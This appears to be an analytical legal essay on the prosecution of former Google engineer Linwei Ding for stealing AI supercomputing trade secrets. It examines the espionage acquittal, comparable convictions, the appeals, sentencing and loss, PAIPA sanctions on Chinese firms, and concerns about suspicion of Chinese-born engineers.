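Section 1831 covers a defendant who knows that a government will benefit as well as one who wants it to. A contractor who sells desks to a ministry may care only about the payment, which is a different motive from wanting to help the ministry, but still knows that the ministry will get the desks. Ding planned to offer state bodies a computing platform, and if he expected them to buy it, he presumably expected it to be useful to them.

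This objection is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 ruling, in which Chhabria found it enough for the indictment to allege that Ding intended to serve government bodies directly. Chhabria may have thought that the plans shown at trial were too vague for Ding to know that any benefit would follow. Zhisuan was tiny and still looking for customers, so Ding could have hoped for future sales without knowing they would happen. That is a better reason to acquit than the profit motive, because nearly everyone who steals trade secrets to start a business wants to make money.

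### Two convictions for comparison

Other engineers who also wanted to profit have been convicted of economic espionage by juries. Ji Wang worked for Corning, the glass and fibre maker, on an $11.4 million project to develop optical fibres for powerful lasers. Corning and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a US military research agency, jointly funded the project. In July 2016 he stole hundreds of files, including manufacturing secrets, and planned to use them in a business in China. A federal jury in New York convicted him in 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*.

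Like Ding, Wang applied to a Chinese talent programme and sought state support for a company of his own, but Wang did both before the theft. He had been negotiating with Chinese government entities since at least 2014, and he applied to the talent programme ten days before the theft. The jury therefore did not have to infer his intent when he took the files from his later conduct.

The benefit to the state was also more definite. Government entities would have invested tens of millions of dollars and become shareholders in Wang's company, so they stood to gain if it did well. Wang gave one of them a business plan advertising that the fibres could go on tanks. Prosecutors said he was pursuing personal profit, but the jury evidently did not think this ruled out an intent to benefit the government.

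Walter Liew's case is legally closer to Ding's because it came from the same federal district in California and the Ninth Circuit reviewed it. Liew, an engineer, obtained DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, with the help of DuPont employees. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors alleged that he made contracts worth about $28 million with the state-owned Pangang Group companies between 1998 and 2011 and supplied them with the technology. A jury convicted him in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his economic espionage convictions three years later, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) reported.

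Liew made money off the Chinese government by selling the secrets to companies it owned. If Ding had signed a contract in early 2022 to build a computer for Lingang Group and then copied Google's designs to fulfil it, wanting to get rich would probably not have been a defense. The two convictions therefore support Chhabria's premise about timing much better than his distinction between profiting from the government and benefiting it.

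Even a long commercial relationship with a state company does not guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors also charged the Pangang companies themselves, and that trial opened on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the case. It gave no reason, so the dismissal is little help in predicting how the Ninth Circuit will view Ding's case.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Next Web called the standard for a government appeal of this kind demanding, but the appeals judges owe Chhabria no deference on whether the evidence was sufficient, which favours the prosecution. They will apply the same test he did, under which prosecutors need only show that some rational jury could have convicted.

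Prosecutors still have to overcome both objections. Even if the Ninth Circuit decides that someone can seek profit and also intend to benefit a government, the acquittal will stand unless the judges also accept that Ding had that intent during the theft, or that the December download counts. The timing objection is harder to overcome, because it depends on evidence prosecutors did not have and an argument they apparently did not make to the jury.

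If the court restores the jury's verdict, Ding would return to Chhabria for sentencing on the espionage counts. If the government loses, prosecutors cannot try him again on those counts.

Ding's own appeal could also affect the espionage counts. He was convicted of completed crimes, which require that the documents actually were trade secrets. If the Ninth Circuit finds insufficient evidence that they were, neither the theft convictions nor a restored espionage verdict could stand.

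## How much harm was done, and how Congress and officials use the cases

Theft of trade secrets is a crime even if the owner loses nothing, so neither conviction settled how much harm the thefts did. The judges had to consider the harm when they sentenced Zhang and Ding. Officials have made claims about harm to the country as well as to the companies, and have mostly relied on Ding's case to support them.

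### Actual and intended loss

Federal judges measure the harm from a theft mainly in dollars. The Sentencing Guidelines generally use the larger of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm that the theft foreseeably caused, and intended loss is the financial harm the defendant meant to cause, even if it never happened. Both are hard to calculate for a trade secret, because the owner still has the information after a thief copies it. A court may use the cost of developing the secret as a guide, but that can greatly overstate the damage.

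The loss figure can add years to a sentence. Under the table in force when Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding, a first offender convicted of theft of trade secrets starts with a range of zero to six months. A loss of more than $1.5 million raises the range to 41 to 51 months, before other adjustments.

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They put his sentencing range at zero to six months, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he intended to cause any. They cited Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. They wrote that this finding "underscores the weakness of the government's intended-loss theory".

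Their position was consistent with the theft verdict. The jury could convict Ding if he merely knew that he would injure Google, but intended loss covers only harm that a defendant purposely sought, and prosecutors must put an amount on it. An engineer who copies designs for a rival computer may know that this will hurt his employer without intending it to lose any particular sum. But Zhisuan's poor prospects helped Ding less than his lawyers suggested, because the Guidelines count intended harm even if it was unlikely to occur.

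Witnesses at Ding's trial disagreed about what the documents were worth. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. Law360 reported that prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor to show that the technology was extremely valuable. Even if the documents were too incomplete to copy from, they might still save a competitor months of work.

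There was much less evidence of actual loss. Prosecutors did not show that Ding opened the documents after uploading them to his private account, according to The Wire China, although he downloaded them in December 2023. The closest thing to a disclosure was a product video he made in August 2023 for MiraclePlus, the investment programme. Prosecutors alleged that it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built, and a MiraclePlus executive watched it three days after Ding uploaded it. But a demonstration reveals far less than a specification. Google kept its documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that a competitor obtained them, so The Next Web exaggerated when it wrote that the material was "still gone" whatever the legal outcome.

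### The sentences

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller reported that Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but it was summarizing a Reuters report, so Miller's figure is probably right.

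The prison term is about twice the top of the sentencing range that the defence proposed, so Chhabria either calculated a higher range or went above that one. He also ordered restitution, rejecting the defence's request that Ding pay Google nothing. Restitution can cover costs other than lost sales, such as a victim's expenses in helping a criminal investigation, so the order does not establish that Google lost sales.

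The sentence may have been deliberately set one day short of a year. Immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very likely. Ding, a Chinese citizen, could still lose his green card because of the conviction.

Judge Davila gave Zhang a lighter sentence of 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $146,984 in restitution. Apple abandoned its car project later the same month, so it never sold a car that used the circuit board in Zhang's file.

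Two other engineers received longer terms for the same crime. Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and for helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months and fined him $100,000, the Justice Department announced. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving-car project before going to Uber. Prosecutors asked for 27 months in the *United States’ Sentencing Memo* (2020), citing "the egregiousness of the conduct" and the need to deter others. He received 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

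| Defendant | Owner of the secrets | Prison sentence | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Apple | 120 days | $146,984 |
| Ding | Google | 12 months less a day | Nearly $190,000 |
| Levandowski | Google | 18 months, later pardoned | About $756,000 |
| Gong | A research company developing technology for the US government | 46 months | $77,408 |

Gong owed less than half as much restitution as Ding, but his prison sentence was almost four times as long. The military use of what Gong took probably explains much of the difference. Ding's files described some of the most advanced computers in the world, but his lawyers could tell the jury that no military technology was involved.

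### Sanctions after the acquittal

Seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies under PAIPA. Congress had created this power before anyone at Google knew about the theft, in a law that took effect on 5 January 2023 (50 U.S.C. § 1709, published by GovInfo). The law covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, or who give significant support to such a theft. The theft must also threaten US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

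That test does not require a foreign government to benefit, so Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts did not rule out sanctions. His theft convictions remained, and even if the Ninth Circuit overturned them, the sanctions would not automatically end.

The State Department first used PAIPA in February 2026, when it sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, along with his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Operation Zero brokered hacking tools, and its business was allegedly dealing in stolen secrets, whereas MiraclePlus invests in start-ups and had invested in Ding's.

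The department sanctioned Zhisuan because it found that the company had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, ABC News reported. It sanctioned MiraclePlus for providing financial or other support, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). It sanctioned the other three, two funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of the funds owns, because of those ties.

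The dates complicate the finding against Zhisuan. PAIPA covers only thefts that occurred on or after 5 January 2023, and Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets by the end of July 2022. Zhisuan was not founded until October 2023, several months after the last upload. The department can say that Zhisuan benefited, because Ding raised money by promising to replicate Google's platform. But investors may have been paying for his experience, which he was free to advertise, rather than for the documents.

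MiraclePlus is a harder case. Its founder, Lu Qi, once ran Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The firm offers every start-up it accepts the same terms, $300,000 for a 7% stake. It signed its agreement with Ding on 20 November 2023, long after he had copied the documents, so it is very unlikely to have financed the copying. It did, however, finance a company whose founder still had the files. Prosecutors had also told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus with a fake reference. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) rightly noted that the department's finding does not establish that MiraclePlus took anything from Google.

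The main measure is severe. It freezes the companies' property under US jurisdiction and prohibits all transactions with them except importing goods, according to OFAC. The notice adds four narrower measures:

- US banks may not lend a company more than $10 million in any 12 months.
- Nobody may carry out foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction in which the companies have an interest.
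- Banks may not make transfers under US jurisdiction that involve the companies.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

These largely repeat the general prohibition. PAIPA requires officials to impose at least five measures from a list when they sanction a company, which probably explains the overlap.

The sanctions may matter little to a company as small as Zhisuan. MiraclePlus has more to lose, because it invests in many start-ups that may want American customers or investors. OFAC gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and the three related companies, but gave no such period for Zhisuan.

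IANS's account of the State Department's announcement mentions the jury's verdict on the seven theft counts but not the espionage verdict or the acquittal. The department described the theft as benefiting Ding and Chinese technology companies and did not mention the Chinese government. That description was accurate and consistent with Chhabria's ruling, but a reader of the announcement would not learn that the judge had found insufficient evidence of a link to the state.

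China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term research and investment, and denied that stealing trade secrets had played any part. Nothing in Zhisuan's record suggests that Google's documents advanced Chinese AI, but one failed start-up is too little evidence to show whether theft has contributed to the country's progress.

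### What officials have used Ding's case to show

Officials gave the case great prominence from the start. In March 2024 Attorney General Merrick Garland and FBI Director Christopher Wray both commented publicly on what was then a four-count theft indictment. The Justice Department made a modest accusation, that Ding had been secretly working with two companies based in China (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). The evidence at trial supported that claim, and Chhabria's later rulings left it intact.

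The interagency Disruptive Technology Strike Force coordinated Ding's case, according to Deccan Herald's *Engineer faces new US charges he stole AI secrets for companies* (2025). The Justice and Commerce departments launched the strike force in February 2023. Adams and Brown explain that it was meant to combat illegal exports of sensitive technology to hostile states. Ding's case is an imperfect example of that problem, since none of his 14 counts was for breaking export controls and the government failed to prove the link to a state.

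The case offers some indirect support for export controls on chips. In early 2023 Ding and Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, planned to buy a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100. The United States had restricted sales of both to China the previous autumn. Google's designs would have been little use to the pair without thousands of chips to connect, so the restrictions could have hampered them even if nobody had discovered the theft.

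When the Justice Department announced the espionage charges in February 2025, it presented Ding's application to the Shanghai talent programme as part of a wider pattern of Chinese rewards for research done abroad. The FBI has also warned that such programmes encourage theft. But Ding applied long after his last upload, so his case is poor evidence that a talent programme prompted anyone to steal. Ji Wang's case is much better evidence, because he applied before he took Corning's files.

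After the verdict, officials called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to Telangana Today's *US jury convicts ex-Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China*. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said the conviction exposed "a calculated breach of trust". These statements, like the Justice Department's claim about two state-controlled entities, matched what the jury had decided. Since August, nobody can cite the case as an espionage conviction unless the Ninth Circuit restores the verdict. "Calculated" also fits poorly with Chhabria's view of the theft as disorganized, although Ding took some steps to deceive Google.

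State Department spokesman Tommy Pigott, announcing the sanctions in October, called trade-secret theft "a serious threat to US economic, foreign policy, and national security interests". Ding's case partly supports this, since a single engineer copied valuable designs for AI computers and planned to build a similar system in China. How much damage he could have done is much less certain, given Zhisuan's difficulties and the small loss implied by his sentence.

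The Next Web linked the case to two other American complaints, the smuggling of AI chips and the large-scale distillation of American models (training a new model on another model's answers). Neither requires an insider to copy confidential files, so better protection against someone like Ding would do little to stop them. His conviction also isn't evidence of how common they are.

The Ding case is better evidence for stronger company security than for new criminal laws or sanctions. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". Google's witnesses said that one system recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and that Ding had copied text in a way that removed the identifying details another tool looked for. That makes the failure easier to understand, but a company can fix such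 weaknesses itself.

### Suspicion of Chinese-born engineers

Critics object that prosecutions like these encourage officials and employers to suspect people because of where they were born. The objection predates Ding's case. During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted a series of American academics of Chinese origin, and most of the cases failed. Rights groups criticized the programme, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022 but said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways.

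Chhabria gave the objection some weight in 2025, when he said he suspected that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded people of Chinese descent from the jury, Eslinger reported. The Supreme Court has barred prosecutors since 1986 from removing potential jurors because of their race. Chhabria's ruling on the jury did not address why prosecutors had charged Ding.

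Prosecutors denied that Ding's nationality mattered. One of them, Casey Boome, told the jury that leaving a company to start a business in China was not a crime. Levandowski's case supports the denial on the theft charges, because prosecutors sought more than two years in prison for another former Google engineer in a case that involved no Chinese employer. But his case doesn't show whether prosecutors would have added espionage charges on similarly thin evidence about, for example, a French start-up and the French government.

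Zhang and Ding's convictions also give no reason to suspect Chinese-born engineers in general. Both men came under suspicion because of their conduct. Zhang's supervisor thought he was being evasive about his new job, and someone told Google about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Screening employees by birthplace would have cast suspicion on many innocent people, while a check on large transfers to private accounts could have found Ding's uploads in 2022.

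Others worry that enforcement is too weak. Eftimiades said he had seen conduct like Ding's in other cases, though rarely so blatant, which suggests that more careful thieves may escape. Google's vice-president for regulatory affairs, Lee-Anne Mulholland, said the verdict sent "a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences". A year in prison might not deter an engineer who hopes to make a fortune from a start-up. But a longer sentence would deter only people who expected to be caught, and Ding had little reason to expect that after uploading documents for a year without anyone at Google asking him about them.
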